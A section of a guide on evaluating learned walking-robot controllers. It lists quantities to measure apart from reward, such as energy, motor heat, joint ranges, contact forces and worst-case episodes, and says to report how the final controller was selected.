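### What to measure apart from reward

The training reward helps check that learning worked, but a report on choosing a controller should also include quantities measured independently of the reward. For a walking robot, these might be the following.

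| Quantity | What to report | What might otherwise go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Physical evidence, such as a foot off the ground | A skill that exists only in an average |
| Energy | Battery energy per metre, and power when standing still | Current used to hold a load |
| Heat | Temperature of the hottest motor on a long run | A shutdown with the battery half full |
| Posture | The range of every joint, including joints with no reward term | A waist stuck at its limit |
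| Contact | The largest forces on the ground, objects and people | Hard landings or a dangerous grip |
| Bad cases | The worst tenth of episodes and the worst direction of push | Rare disasters behind a safe average |

The measurements should come from the controller as it will run on the robot, without exploration noise, and with disturbances at random times. Some measurements should come from the real robot where possible, since a simulator that does not model motor heating cannot show which controller overheats.

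The report should also state how many seeds, checkpoints and reward settings the designer compared, what rule the designer used to choose among them, and whether the final figures come from new tests. A 90% success rate should be interpreted differently if the controller was the best of 200 than if it was the only one trained. If the designer also tuned the reward, the report should name the learning algorithm used, because a reward fitted to one algorithm may rank badly with another.

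Figures for the runners-up are also worth including. If a report gives only A's speed of 3.0, readers won't learn that C runs two thirds as fast on a third of the energy. A user with a small battery might prefer C.
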